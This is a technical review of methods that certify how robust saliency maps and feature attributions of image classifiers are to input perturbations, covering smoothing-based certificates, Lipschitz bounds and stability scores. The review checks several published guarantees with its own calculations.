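### Dividing by the largest score

Using more noisy copies did not give scaled SmoothGrad an informative guarantee. Levine and colleagues tested it on 64 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They set K to a fifth of all 150,528 numbers and the budget to 0.03, with colour values between 0 and 1. The guarantee they report is the level that 60% of the images reached or exceeded, and they call the results for scaled SmoothGrad vacuous.

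A version that averages squared gradients did no better. Its best certified overlap was 0.00023, or about 7 of the top 30,106 numbers. Two unrelated maps would share about 6,000 of them (own calculation).

The certified budget was also small. An attacker who may change every colour value by 8 brightness levels, as in the main examples of Ghorbani and colleagues, can move an image of this size by a distance of 12.2, about 400 times that budget (own calculation).

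The scores are still divided by the largest one. If one number in the gradient is far larger than the others, it gets a score of 1 and the other scores end up close to zero. Two scores of 0.4 and 0.2 might become 0.02 and 0.01. The first is still twice the second, but their order is much harder to certify. The table gives the largest budget, as a multiple of the noise σ, for which the floor function guarantees the order of such a pair in an image with 150,528 numbers (own calculation).

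| Scores | Exact averages | 8,192 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.29σ | 0.20σ | none |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.14σ | none | none |

Squeezing the scores halves the budget even with exact averages. With a finite number of copies, squeezing does more harm because the scores shrink while the sampling error stays the same size. At a budget of 0.03 and noise of 0.2, a pixel needs an average score of about 0.09 to be certifiably ahead of a pixel with a score of zero. Any pixel whose gradient is always less than an eleventh of the largest one falls short. Squaring the scores shrinks them further, turning 0.1 into 0.01.

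Levine and colleagues replaced the scaled scores with 0s and 1s. In each noisy copy, the largest gradient values (the top tenth, for example) get a 1 and the rest get a 0. Averaging these across the copies gives the new map, which they call Sparsified SmoothGrad. In a relaxed version, τ is the share of values that stay above zero, and γ is the share clipped to 1. Values in between keep their proportions. Scaled SmoothGrad belongs to the same family, so comparing the methods can show which step matters.

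| Method | Values set to 0 | Values set to 1 | Certificate on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled SmoothGrad | none | only the largest | vacuous |
| Relaxed, no clipping (γ = 0) | all below the top share τ | only the largest | nearly vacuous |
| Relaxed, γ = 0.01 | all below the top share τ | top 1% | slightly worse than Sparsified SmoothGrad |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | all below the top share τ | the whole top share τ | not vacuous |

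Setting the low values to zero hardly helps as long as the largest value sets the scale. The second and third rows differ only in the clipping of the top 1%, which turns a nearly empty certificate into a useful one.

Levine and colleagues also prove why marks work so well. Each noisy copy has exactly τn marked pixels, so the average scores always add up to τn, and only a limited number of pixels can have a high average. A pixel marked in at least half of the copies has a score of at least 0.5. The worst perturbation can lower a score of 0.5 only to a certain floor, which also accounts for sampling error. The pixel's certified rank is therefore no worse than τn divided by that floor.

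With a budget of 0.03, noise of 0.2 and 8,192 copies, that floor is 0.32 (own calculation). A number that is in the top 10% in at least half of the copies is therefore guaranteed, at the chosen confidence, to stay in the top 31%. Guaranteeing a place in the top 20% would require marking only about the top 6.4%. With unlimited copies and a tiny budget, the floor approaches 0.5, and marking the top 10% would be enough to guarantee a place in the top 20%.

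### A certificate for a different map

An obvious objection is that this certificate covers Sparsified SmoothGrad and not SmoothGrad, the map people wanted certified. SmoothGrad averages the size of the gradient at each input value, while Sparsified SmoothGrad counts how often that gradient is among the largest. With τ = 0.1, an input value whose gradient always ranks first gets the same perfect score as one whose gradient always ranks 15,000th.

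Levine and colleagues reply that the new maps look as good as the old ones, and show examples side by side. They also point out that people often clip the highest values before displaying a saliency map. That is a fair defence of the clipping, but similar-looking maps don't show that the top pixels keep their order.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how many of the top k pixels lie inside the object that a person had outlined in the photograph. For k below 10, it left Sparsified SmoothGrad out of the plot because the method's accuracy was too low. Liu and colleagues used 50 noisy copies of each image, so each number in the map could take only 51 possible scores, and they broke the resulting ties at random. More copies reduce the number of ties, but even 8,192 copies allow only 8,193 scores for 150,528 numbers. They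 also tested a version that breaks ties by the sum of the noisy maps, which restores some of the discarded information.

A saliency map can be robust even when its certificate is empty. Levine and colleagues attacked several smoothed maps directly, using small colour photographs. The relaxed sparsified map held up much better than SmoothGrad, but only about as well as the squared version, whose certificates on ImageNet were close to zero. The comparison is only suggestive, because attacks can miss the worst case and these used a different dataset. Still, it fits the view that the squared version's certificate is empty because of how its scores are scaled.

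They also checked whether training a network to resist attacks on its labels would protect its saliency maps. On handwritten digits, this training raised the overlap under attack only from 57.3% to 58.5%. Training directly against attacks on the map raised the overlap above 80%, but without any proof.

Sparsified maps turned out to be useful beyond the top-K overlap. Anani and colleagues later used them to certify individual pixels.

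### Ranks as votes

Liu and colleagues also discarded gradient sizes but used a different kind of proof, taken from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Differential privacy adds noise so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the published result. Liu and colleagues add noise to the image, aiming to ensure that a small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy maps. Rényi divergence measures how different the two distributions are.

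The method ranks the pixels in each noisy copy and gives each pixel a fixed number of points for its rank. The points fall gradually from the first rank to the last, instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at a cutoff. The final map shows each pixel's average points across the copies. Because the points depend on rank and not on the size of the gradient, an extreme value can't compress the other scores.

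The certificate compares the largest divergence an attacker can cause with the smallest divergence needed to push a given number of pixels out of the top k. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a Euclidean budget L, the largest is αL²/2σ², where α is a freely chosen parameter of the divergence. The smallest is the divergence needed to make the lowest scores inside the top k equal to the highest scores outside it. An attacker who can't cause that much divergence can't push that many pixels out of the top k.

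Liu and colleagues report their main improvement against attacks that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, as the original 2017 attacks did. A Euclidean guarantee like that of Levine and colleagues also covers such attacks, but the change it permits per number is smaller by a factor of √n, which is 388 for an image of n = 150,528 numbers. Liu and colleagues report guarantees without this loss. They used the VGG-16 classifier, photographs with outlined objects, noise of 0.1 and 50 copies.

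| Largest change per pixel | Reported guarantee for the overlap | Overlap left by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

The guarantee in the first row looks almost too good. Liu and colleagues designed the attack against the plain gradient map, then applied the altered images to their own method. If the guarantee were correct, this transferred attack would have come within 0.2 percentage points of the worst possible result.

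The proof for per-pixel budgets has a gap because it calculates the divergence for noise on a single number and applies the result to the whole image. An attacker with a per-pixel budget can shift every number at once, and the divergences of independent noise terms add up. With a change of 0.03 and noise of 0.1, each number contributes about 0.17, or about 25,000 for an image with 150,528 numbers. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives 2.7 (own calculation). The proof therefore doesn't support the guarantees in the table, so they may be false rather than trivial.

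The derivation for Euclidean budgets doesn't have this gap, because the divergence of bell-curve noise depends only on the Euclidean length of the shift. But it applies to the exact average, and 50 copies are again too few to estimate it accurately. Liu and colleagues control the sampling error with the same kind of inequality as Levine and colleagues. For 150,528 numbers at 95% confidence, this inequality allows an error of 0.39 in each score, while all the scores add up to only 1 (own calculation).

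The measured improvement doesn't depend on the proof. With only five noisy copies, 50.8% of the new maps' top pixels survived the attack, compared with 22.1% for Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 30 copies, the figures were 65.7% and 57.0%. Ties probably explain part of the larger gap at five copies, since five maps of zeros and ones give each pixel only six possible scores. The new maps also placed more of their top pixels inside the outlined objects than Sparsified SmoothGrad did, even when it used better tie-breaking.

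### The centre of a ball instead of an average

The methods so far keep the scores within fixed limits because a single huge value could otherwise shift the average by any amount. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average. It computes the output for many noisy copies of the input, looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and uses the centre of that ball as the smoothed output. A few extreme outputs don't affect the centre, however extreme they are, so the guarantee needs no attribution ceiling M.

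The guarantee uses a larger ball around the same centre, with a radius R large enough to contain a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs, or 84% if the budget ε equals the noise σ. After any perturbation within the budget, at least half of the outputs still fall inside this ball. The smallest ball for the altered input also contains at least half of the new outputs, so the two balls share a point. Its radius is at most R, so the two centres are at most 2R apart.

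The smallest ball is hard to find, so Kumar and Goldstein instead use the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound from 2R to 3R.

Centre smoothing works well for some outputs. Kumar and Goldstein applied it to a face detector that draws a box around each face. With a budget twice as large as the noise, it guaranteed that the box for any altered image would overlap the original box by at least 80%, measured as intersection over union. They also compared it with a slightly improved version of the 2qM rule, an older bound for ordinary averages that multiplies the share q by the sum of the longest and shortest possible outputs. For two image-reconstruction tasks, the older bound was 19.04 and 37.69, and centre smoothing gave smaller values at every budget.

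Attributions are a harder case if one compares them by cosine similarity. Bounding the distance between the centres of two overlapping balls uses the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The quantity 1 − cosine violates it. Between a vector and its copy turned by 30 degrees, this quantity is 0.134, so two such turns add up to 0.268, but a single turn of 60 degrees gives 0.500.

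A weaker triangle inequality does hold, in which the direct distance is at most twice the length of the detour. Kumar and Goldstein show that the method works with this rule, but the bound grows from 3R to 10R. For maps without negative scores, 1 − cosine can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if R is below 0.1. If the budget equals the noise level, this requires at least 84% of the noisy maps to have a cosine above 0.9 with the central one.

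Wang and Kong obtained their trivial bound of 1.207 in 2024 with an older certificate, centre smoothing. They tested it on handwritten digits, using a network trained by the method of Chen and colleagues and noise equal to the budget. As the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5, the bound rose from 1.207 to 1.729, 1.843, 1.907 and 1.998. Even for signed maps, the last value excludes only cosines below −0.998, so the map could still become almost the opposite of the original.

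The noisy maps were probably quite similar, and most of the information was lost in the multiplication by ten. If Wang and Kong's bounds contain the full factor of 10, R was between 0.12 and 0.20. At least 84% of the noisy maps then had a cosine with the central map of at least 0.88 at the smallest budget and at least 0.80 at the largest (own calculation).

Measuring the angle between two maps would avoid part of this loss, because angles obey the ordinary triangle inequality. Kumar and Goldstein used angles in other experiments, with a factor of 3. A cosine of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees, and three times that is 85 degrees, which guarantees a cosine of at least 0.08. This is no longer trivial for maps without negative scores, but far below the 0.64 that two unrelated half-normal maps reach by chance. At the largest budget, the bound on the angle grows to 111 degrees, which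 is trivial again because maps without negative scores are never more than 90 degrees apart (own calculation).

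## 2022 to 2024: guarantees built on how fast the model can change

Smoothing certificates limit how much of an average a perturbation can replace. Another family of bounds limits how fast the attribution changes as the input moves:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ C · ε

If the constant C is 5, a perturbation of length 0.02 can move the attribution by at most 0.1. Such a bound needs no noise and no attribution ceiling, and it is proportional to the perturbation budget ε, so it shrinks to zero as ε does. But once ε exceeds the observed attribution's length divided by C, the bound no longer restricts the direction of the new attribution.

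For gradient-based attributions, C may not exist. In the four-pixel model, the saliency map jumps where the first two pixels are equally bright, so no finite constant can bound how fast it changes there.

### The slope at a single image

Wang and Kong removed the jumps in 2023 by replacing every ReLU with softplus, the smooth curve log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which gets closer to a ReLU as β grows. The attribution then has a derivative at x, a matrix H that describes how fast each score changes with each input value. A small perturbation δ changes the attribution by about Hδ. If ξmax is the largest factor by which H stretches any vector (its largest singular value), then

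‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξmax · ε

The bound is exact if the attribution is linear over the whole ball of radius ε. Two opposite perturbations of size ε reach it, both along the direction that H stretches most. Requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower the bound, because in the linear approximation the boundary with the runner-up label is flat and can exclude at most one of them.

The result assumes local linearity, though, so it is not a full certificate. H describes the slope at x, and the slope nearby may be much steeper. The table shows this for the saliency map of the four-pixel image with softplus and a budget of 0.02 (own calculation).

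| β | ξmax · ε at the image | Largest actual change | Steepest slope anywhere · ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.36 | 2.51 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 4.24 | 30 |

At β = 10, the map changes so gradually that all three values agree. At β = 1,000, the map changes only in a narrow band around the point where the first two pixels are equal. The image lies just outside that band, where the slope is almost zero, so the bound from the local slope is too low by a factor of almost 800. The steepest slope anywhere gives a true bound of 30, but this is trivial because no two saliency maps of this model are more than 4.24 apart.

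Wang and Kong argue that the assumption is mild because training for robustness tends to smooth a network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they measured an error of between 0.07 and 0.09 in the linear approximation, which they call negligible next to an average attribution length of 3.47. But the error should be compared with the change that the bound limits. For a budget of 4 brightness levels per value, their bounds on that change average between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the network, so an error of 0.07 would not be negligible.

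They also offer a correction for images where the assumption fails. It applies the perturbation predicted from H to be the worst, measures the actual change, and raises the bound if the change exceeds it. This checks only one of infinitely many perturbations, and H doesn't determine whether to add or subtract it. In the row for β = 100, the perturbation that brings the first two pixels past each other raises the bound to the correct 2.51. The opposite perturbation changes the map by only 1.05, so the correction would keep the false bound of 2.36 (own calculation).

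### When every pixel may change

If each of the d input values can change by up to ε, the whole perturbation can be as long as √d·ε. Wang and Kong's simplest bound is therefore √d·ξmax·ε. The factor √d is 28 for a handwritten digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

Their tighter version uses the matrix P that gives the squared length of the change as a sum over pairs of input values, Σ Pᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ. No product δᵢδⱼ can exceed ε² in size, so

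‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε · √(Σ |Pᵢⱼ|)

This helps when P is nearly diagonal, with each input value mostly affecting its own score. Wang and Kong find this pattern for integrated gradients. The derivative of that attribution consists of the average gradient, which lies on the diagonal, and a term with second derivatives, which they argue is small when softplus is close to a ReLU. (The same second derivatives are huge inside the narrow bands where neurons switch, so this argument has the weakness of the local slope.)

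For one CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 0.1 per value, the simple bound would be about 14, while the tighter one averages 0.76 (own calculation from the reported averages).

### From distance to angle

A limit on how far the attribution can move also limits how far it can turn. If the attribution is drawn as an arrow of length a from the origin and can move by at most t, the tip of the new arrow lies in a ball of radius t around the old tip. The new arrow turns furthest when it is tangent to the ball.

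At the touching point, that line meets the ball's radius at a right angle. The origin, the touching point and the centre of the ball form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is a and whose side opposite the turning angle is t. The sine of the angle is therefore t/a, which gives

cosine ≥ √(1 − t²/a²)

An attribution that reaches this limit is also shorter than the original, with length √(a² − t²). If t is larger than a, the origin lies inside the ball and the new attribution can point in any direction.

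| t as a share of a | Largest turn | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 0.77 | 50° | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 64° | 0.44 |
| 1 | 90° | 0 |
| more than 1 | 180° | −1 |

For signed attributions, the guarantee excludes every negative cosine as long as t is below a, but excludes nothing once t exceeds a. For maps of absolute values, it stops being useful sooner, because the guaranteed cosine exceeds the chance level of 0.64 only when t is below 0.77a.

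### Ten million attacks

Wang and Kong compared their bounds with the results of more than 10 million attacks. The table covers integrated gradients on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Each range spans the averages of six networks, all trained to resist attacks on their labels or attributions. The last column counts attacks that moved the attribution further than the uncorrected distance bound allows.

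| Images | Budget | Average turn under attack | Average bound on the turn | Outside the distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | length 0.05 | 1.9–3.7° | 6.9–7.3° | 1.3–6.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | length 0.05 | 5.5–10.1° | 8.8–13.0° | 0–6.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.1 | 0.3–2.7° | 3.8–4.8° | 0–0.4% |
| MNIST | 0.05 per pixel | 11–18° | 26–64° | none |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 per pixel | 9–19° | 44–55° | none |
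| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 per value | 22–31° | 35–45° | none |

These bounds are far from trivial for signed attributions. The weakest, 64° on MNIST, leaves a thin margin. The sine of that angle is 0.90, so a budget 11% larger would remove the guarantee for an image whose bound equals this average (own calculation).

The failures in the first three rows confirm that ξmax·ε is an estimate, not a certificate. They may also understate the problem, because Wang and Kong tested these rows with a standard attack designed to change labels. An attack on the attributions themselves would probably break the bound more often. For the per-pixel rows, they used the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, which targets attributions. The bound held there, but it takes the absolute value of every entry of P, which adds slack that can hide errors in the linear approximation.

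The correction brought every attacked attribution back inside the bound, but it sometimes made the bound much looser. For an ImageNet network trained against attacks on labels, 3.3% of the attacked attributions had fallen outside the bound, and the correction raised the average bound from 0.16 to 0.52. Some of the reported bounds for larger budgets look wrong. Since ξmax doesn't depend on the budget, tripling the budget should triple the uncorrected bound, but the reported CIFAR-10 values grow fivefold.

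### Removing features instead of taking gradients

Attributions that remove features avoid the problem of jumps. They depend on the model's outputs and not on its gradients, so a Lipschitz constant L of the model is enough. Lin and colleagues derive a bound in three steps:

- Some features are replaced by fixed baseline values. The perturbation still changes the output by at most L·ε.
- A Shapley value averages differences between two outputs. Each output can move by L·ε, so the score can move by at most 2L·ε.
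- If each of d scores moves by at most 2L·ε, the whole attribution moves by at most 2√d·L·ε.

In the four-pixel model with a black baseline, the Shapley values are (0.78, 0.75, 0.20, 0.10). Dimming the first pixel by 0.02 changes them to (0.735, 0.765, 0.20, 0.10), a distance of 0.05. The bound on this distance is 2 · 2 · 3.74 · 0.02 = 0.30, which guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 between the two vectors (own calculation).

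The factor √d could make the bound trivial for images, but for some methods it is only an artifact of the proof. Shapley values are linear in the model's outputs, so the change in the attribution is the vector of Shapley values for the changes in output. Those changes lie between −L·ε and L·ε, a range of 2·L·ε. Exact Shapley values have a length below 1.6 when outputs span a range of 1, so the change in the attribution has a length below 3.2·L·ε for any number of features (own calculation).

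The limit is even smaller for Banzhaf values, which weight all sets of other features equally. Lin and colleagues prove that the matrix that turns the 2ᵈ outputs into Banzhaf values multiplies a vector's length by at most 2/2^(d/2). The changes in those outputs form a vector of length at most 2^(d/2)·L·ε, so the attribution changes by at most 2L·ε.

| Attribution | Limit proved by Lin and colleagues | Possible improvement (own calculation) |
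|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2√d · Lε | almost none |
| Exact Shapley values | 2√d · Lε | 3.2 · Lε |
| Exact Banzhaf values | 2√d · Lε | 2 · Lε |
| RISE (average output when the feature is present) | √d · Lε | by a factor of 2 at most |

A model can come very close to the limit for leave-one-out if its output falls near the full input and rises near every input with one feature missing. RISE's dependence on √d is also real, since even a linear model reaches half its limit. For exact Shapley values on an image of 784 pixels, the improvement lowers the constant from 56L to 3.2L. The remaining obstacle is the large gap in deep networks between L and the bounds that can be proved for it.

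### Filling in missing features

The constant also depends on what replaces the removed features. It stays at L if the method averages over values drawn from the whole dataset, but becomes L + 2BV if the method draws values conditional on the remaining features. B is the largest possible size of an output, and V measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes with the remaining ones.

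Lin and colleagues tested the bound on a logistic regression with four features, two of them correlated. L is 1.48 for the coefficients that generated the data. The constant L + 2BV is 3.3 at a correlation of 0.75, 11.5 at 0.99 and infinite at 1 (own calculation). But the measured changes stayed moderate even at a correlation of 1.

They attribute the infinite value to a loose inequality in the proof, but the deeper cause seems to be how they measure the change in distribution. When two features are perfectly correlated, the first determines the second, so a tiny shift in the first moves the filled-in value of the second only slightly. They measure this change with total variation, which treats the old and new values as completely different, however close they are, because each is certain. Measuring how far the value moves would give a constant of at most √2·L (own calculation).

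Even without the extra term, the bound is trivial over most of the tested range. It grows by about 5.9 per unit of perturbation. Two vectors of Shapley values can be at most 3.2 apart when outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the bound excludes nothing for perturbations longer than about 0.54 (own calculation). Lin and colleagues tested lengths of up to 2. They acknowledge that their bounds are often "overly conservative" and suggest replacing the global constant with a local one.

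Lin and colleagues trained models with several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, on a wine-quality dataset and three image collections, then moved the inputs in random directions. Stronger weight decay made the attributions change less. The results were similar when they measured the change by correlation, which ignores the attributions' overall size, so smaller attributions don't explain the whole effect. Accuracy hardly changed except on the largest images, where strong weight decay reduced it.

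### Changing the model instead of the input

Lin and colleagues also bound how much an attribution changes when another model f′ replaces the model f. The bound is 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs, or √d times for RISE. It could apply to a compressed copy of a model, whose outputs differ only slightly from the original's.

The limit becomes trivial if the two models disagree completely at even one input. For outputs between 0 and 1, the largest difference is then 1 and the limit is 2√d, but two attributions of size at most √d can't be more than 2√d apart anyway. The disagreement can occur at unrealistic inputs. In one experiment, the first two features were always equal, and the models had coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). Their outputs agreed on all real data, but replacing one of the equal features with a baseline value made the outputs differ,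 and the Shapley values could differ widely.

Filling in values that fit the observed features solves this problem, because only differences between the models on realistic inputs then affect the attributions. In the experiment, the attributions became almost identical. This choice therefore strengthens the guarantee against changed models, although it weakens the one against changed inputs. It also makes a model's use of a sensitive feature harder to hide by altering the model only on unrealistic inputs.

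### Counting pairs instead of covering all of them

A global constant has to cover the steepest point of the model, even if no real input lies near it. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, a paper first circulated in 2022, ask instead how many pairs of inputs behave well. Explainer astuteness is the share of pairs, among those at most r apart, whose explanations differ by at most λ times their distance:

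A(r, λ) = P( ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

If a model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two nearby inputs for a given share of pairs, its explanations provably change by at most 2√d·L times that distance for a similar share. This holds for Shapley values and for methods that remove one feature at a time. For Shapley values, the guaranteed share can be lower because the model's output may change faster on inputs with missing features. For RISE, the factor is √d·L, but the proof requires the limit on the model's output to hold for all nearby pairs.

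Astuteness is measured over random pairs of images, so it can be high even when an attacker can choose a pair with different saliency maps. Suppose the images of the four-pixel model have independent, evenly distributed brightness values, and r is 0.02. In only about 1% of pairs do the two images differ in which of the first two pixels is brighter. In the other 99%, both images have exactly the same saliency map, so astuteness is 0.99 even with λ = 0 (own calculation). An attacker can still flip the map of any image whose first two pixels are nearly equal.

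The choice of λ matters just as much. If no attribution has a norm above M and no two inputs in the data are closer than s, every pair satisfies the astuteness condition once λ reaches 2M/s. Astuteness is then 1 for every explainer whose attributions stay within M, whether or not it is stable.

Khan and colleagues therefore plotted astuteness over a range of λ. When training limited each layer's Lipschitz constant, the curves reached 1 at smaller λ, consistent with the theory. Measured astuteness was always higher than the guaranteed value, by an average of 0.003 to 0.76 depending on the dataset, model and explainer. For handwritten digits, the gap was 0.30 to 0.52, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee could be tighter. They also set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby.

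### What normalising the curve changes

In *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024) propose a score that doesn't depend on a chosen λ. They raise λ until astuteness reaches 1, rescale the horizontal axis so that this point lies at 1, and take the area under the curve. A larger area is supposed to mean a more stable explainer.

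For each pair, divide the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs. The area then equals

1 − (average ratio) / (largest ratio)

The normalised score has a serious flaw, because it can improve when the worst case gets worse (own calculation from the definition). Suppose the ratios for one explainer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its score is 0.5. If one pair in a thousand then has a ratio of 100, the average rises to only 0.6, but the score rises to 0.994. The explainer looks almost perfect even though its worst case is a hundred times worse. Normalising removes the arbitrary choice of λ, but the score no longer shows how fast the explanations change.

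On handwritten digits, SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, scored 0.95 to 0.97 and integrated gradients scored 0.68 to 0.72. Because of this flaw, the scores alone don't establish which method is more stable. For a small test problem, Simpson and colleagues give SHAP a score of 0.99 in the text and 0.78 in a table. The table also lists an average rate of change higher than the average of the maximum rates over the same neighbourhoods, which is impossible.

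They also prove a guarantee for integrated gradients, with

λ = 3L · D / s

where D is the largest distance between two points in the data and s is the smallest. Any two different points are at least s apart, so the guarantee always allows their explanations to differ by 3L·D or more. But if no gradient is longer than L and the baseline is at most D away, two attributions can't differ by more than 2L·D anyway. The guarantee is therefore trivial for every pair in every dataset (own calculation). Dividing by the smallest distance has turned the attribution ceiling into something that looks like a limit on the rate of change.

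### Training for steadier maps

All these bounds improve if the model changes more gently. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) start from a score of the form s(w·x), as Ghorbani and colleagues did, and show that its saliency map changes by at most the product of the largest curvature of s, ‖w‖² and the length of the perturbation. This bound holds for every input because it uses the largest curvature rather than a slope measured at one image. The bound motivates their training method but doesn't certify the deep networks they train.

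They compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause errors. The second kind also blurs the network's internal feature maps. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when random noise was added to the image. Blurring the feature maps reduced the change further.

Relative output stability, a different measure, got worse. It divides the change in the map by the change in the model's outputs, so lower values are better.

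| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the outputs barely do. But their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, and adversarial training also makes the outputs steadier. The measure could therefore get worse even if the explanations change less. On CIFAR-10, blurring recovers almost none of the loss.

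The loss of accuracy is much larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% with ordinary training to 80.5% with adversarial training and 80.8% with blurring. On ImageNette, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with blurring. The stability tests used random noise, not attacks on the maps.

In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the blurred networks easiest to understand, 27% chose those from plain adversarial training and 15% those from ordinary training. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with plain adversarial training and 3.14 with the blurred networks, so the blurring added very little trust beyond adversarial training.

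## 2024: a guarantee with the attribution's maximum in its formula

Wang and Kong's 2023 bounds depend on the slope of the attribution at a single image, so they require second derivatives and can fail if the slope is steeper nearby. In 2024, the two researchers returned to smoothing. Their certificate depends only on the length of the smoothed attribution, the attribution ceiling M, and how much two balls of noise fail to overlap. It applies to any attribution with a finite ceiling, and certifying one ImageNet photograph takes about 15 seconds.

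### From two balls to a cosine

The smoothed attribution h(x) is the average of the attribution over all points in a ball of radius r around the image x. By the 2qM rule, a perturbation moves this average by at most

a = M · V_U / V_S

V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls around the original and altered images, so V_U/V_S equals 2q. Wang and Kong treat a change of length a perpendicular to h(x) as the worst case for the cosine. The new attribution then has length √(‖h‖² + a²) by Pythagoras' theorem.

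This gives their lower bound on the cosine between the smoothed attributions before and after the perturbation:

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²)

The step about right angles contains an error, but even with the formula as published, a large ceiling makes the guarantee uninformative. The table gives T for two levels of overlap (own calculation).

| M as a multiple of ‖h‖ | T if V_U/V_S = 0.1 | T if V_U/V_S = 2 (no overlap) |
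|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

T never reaches zero, so in theory it always excludes some signed maps. But a cosine of 0.0005 allows the map to turn by 89.97 degrees. For an ImageNet photograph, about 42% of unrelated signed maps would have a cosine at least that high (own calculation).

Wang and Kong acknowledge that their lower bound "also becomes trivial" if the ceiling is extremely large, but they call these extreme cases and leave better ceilings to future work. Provable ceilings for deep networks are routinely that large. For the two-input networks that Scaman and Virmaux measured, T is 0.07 with four layers and 0.0003 with ten (own calculation). This calculation uses the product bound as M and assumes no overlap and a smoothed map whose length equals that of the longest gradient at any data point.

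### Balls in many dimensions

With a radius of 3.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, the balls share 91% of their area in two dimensions, where they are discs. They share 4.5% of their volume in the 784 dimensions of a handwritten digit, and a fraction below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph (own calculation).

Only the coordinate in the direction of the shift matters for the overlap. A random point in the ball lies almost at distance r from the centre, but that distance is spread over d coordinates, so in any single direction the point is typically only r/√d away. The shift therefore has to be small compared with r/√d, and not just compared with r. If Z is a draw from a standard bell curve, the common share is approximately

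P( |Z| > √d · ε / 2r )

For the digit, √d is 28 and the threshold is 28 × 0.5 / 7 = 2. In a normal distribution, 4.5% of the weight lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, so V_U/V_S is 1.91. For the photograph, the threshold is 27.7 and V_U/V_S is almost exactly 2.

By the same calculation, a radius of 3.5 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 per pixel for the digit, but only 0.009 per colour value, or about two brightness levels, for the photograph. At a fixed radius, the noise in each value gets weaker as the image grows.

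Wang and Kong require r to exceed ε/2, since otherwise the balls don't overlap. In high dimensions, balls that meet this condition can still have almost no overlap. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, which they test on digits, the balls share less than one part in 10⁴⁹ of their volume.

This is a reason to suspect the formula. If the balls barely overlap, the two averages come from different attributions, and the proof doesn't use the fact that the images are close together. It would work equally well for two unrelated photographs, such as one of a dog and one of a truck. A positive T would then mean that their explanations must point in similar directions just because neither explanation is longer than M.

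### The published results

Wang and Kong certify smoothed integrated gradients. The table lists their bounds for handwritten digits at a budget of 0.5. The networks in the last two columns were trained with a penalty on changes in the attribution, using the method of Chen and colleagues or Wang and Kong's 2022 method. The overlap and the highest possible value of T were calculated for this report and are not from their paper.

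| Radius r | Overlap | Highest possible T | Ordinary training | Chen and colleagues' training | Wang and Kong's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.447 | 0.300 | 0.404 | 0.415 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.447 | 0.314 | 0.419 | 0.427 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003% | 0.447 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.448 |
| 2.0 | 0.05% | 0.447 | 0.373 | 0.473 | 0.479 |
| 2.5 | 0.5% | 0.449 | 0.414 | 0.506 | 0.521 |
| 3.0 | 2.0% | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.547 | 0.575 |
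| 3.5 | 4.5% | 0.464 | 0.506 | 0.591 | 0.639 |

The only bounds reported for ImageNet are for a network with ordinary training. They range from 0.26 to 0.30 at a budget of 0.5, from 0.17 to 0.25 at a budget of 1, and from 0.18 to 0.20 at a budget of 2. Even if all of them were correct, they would be weak, since a cosine of 0.30 allows the attribution to turn by 72 degrees.

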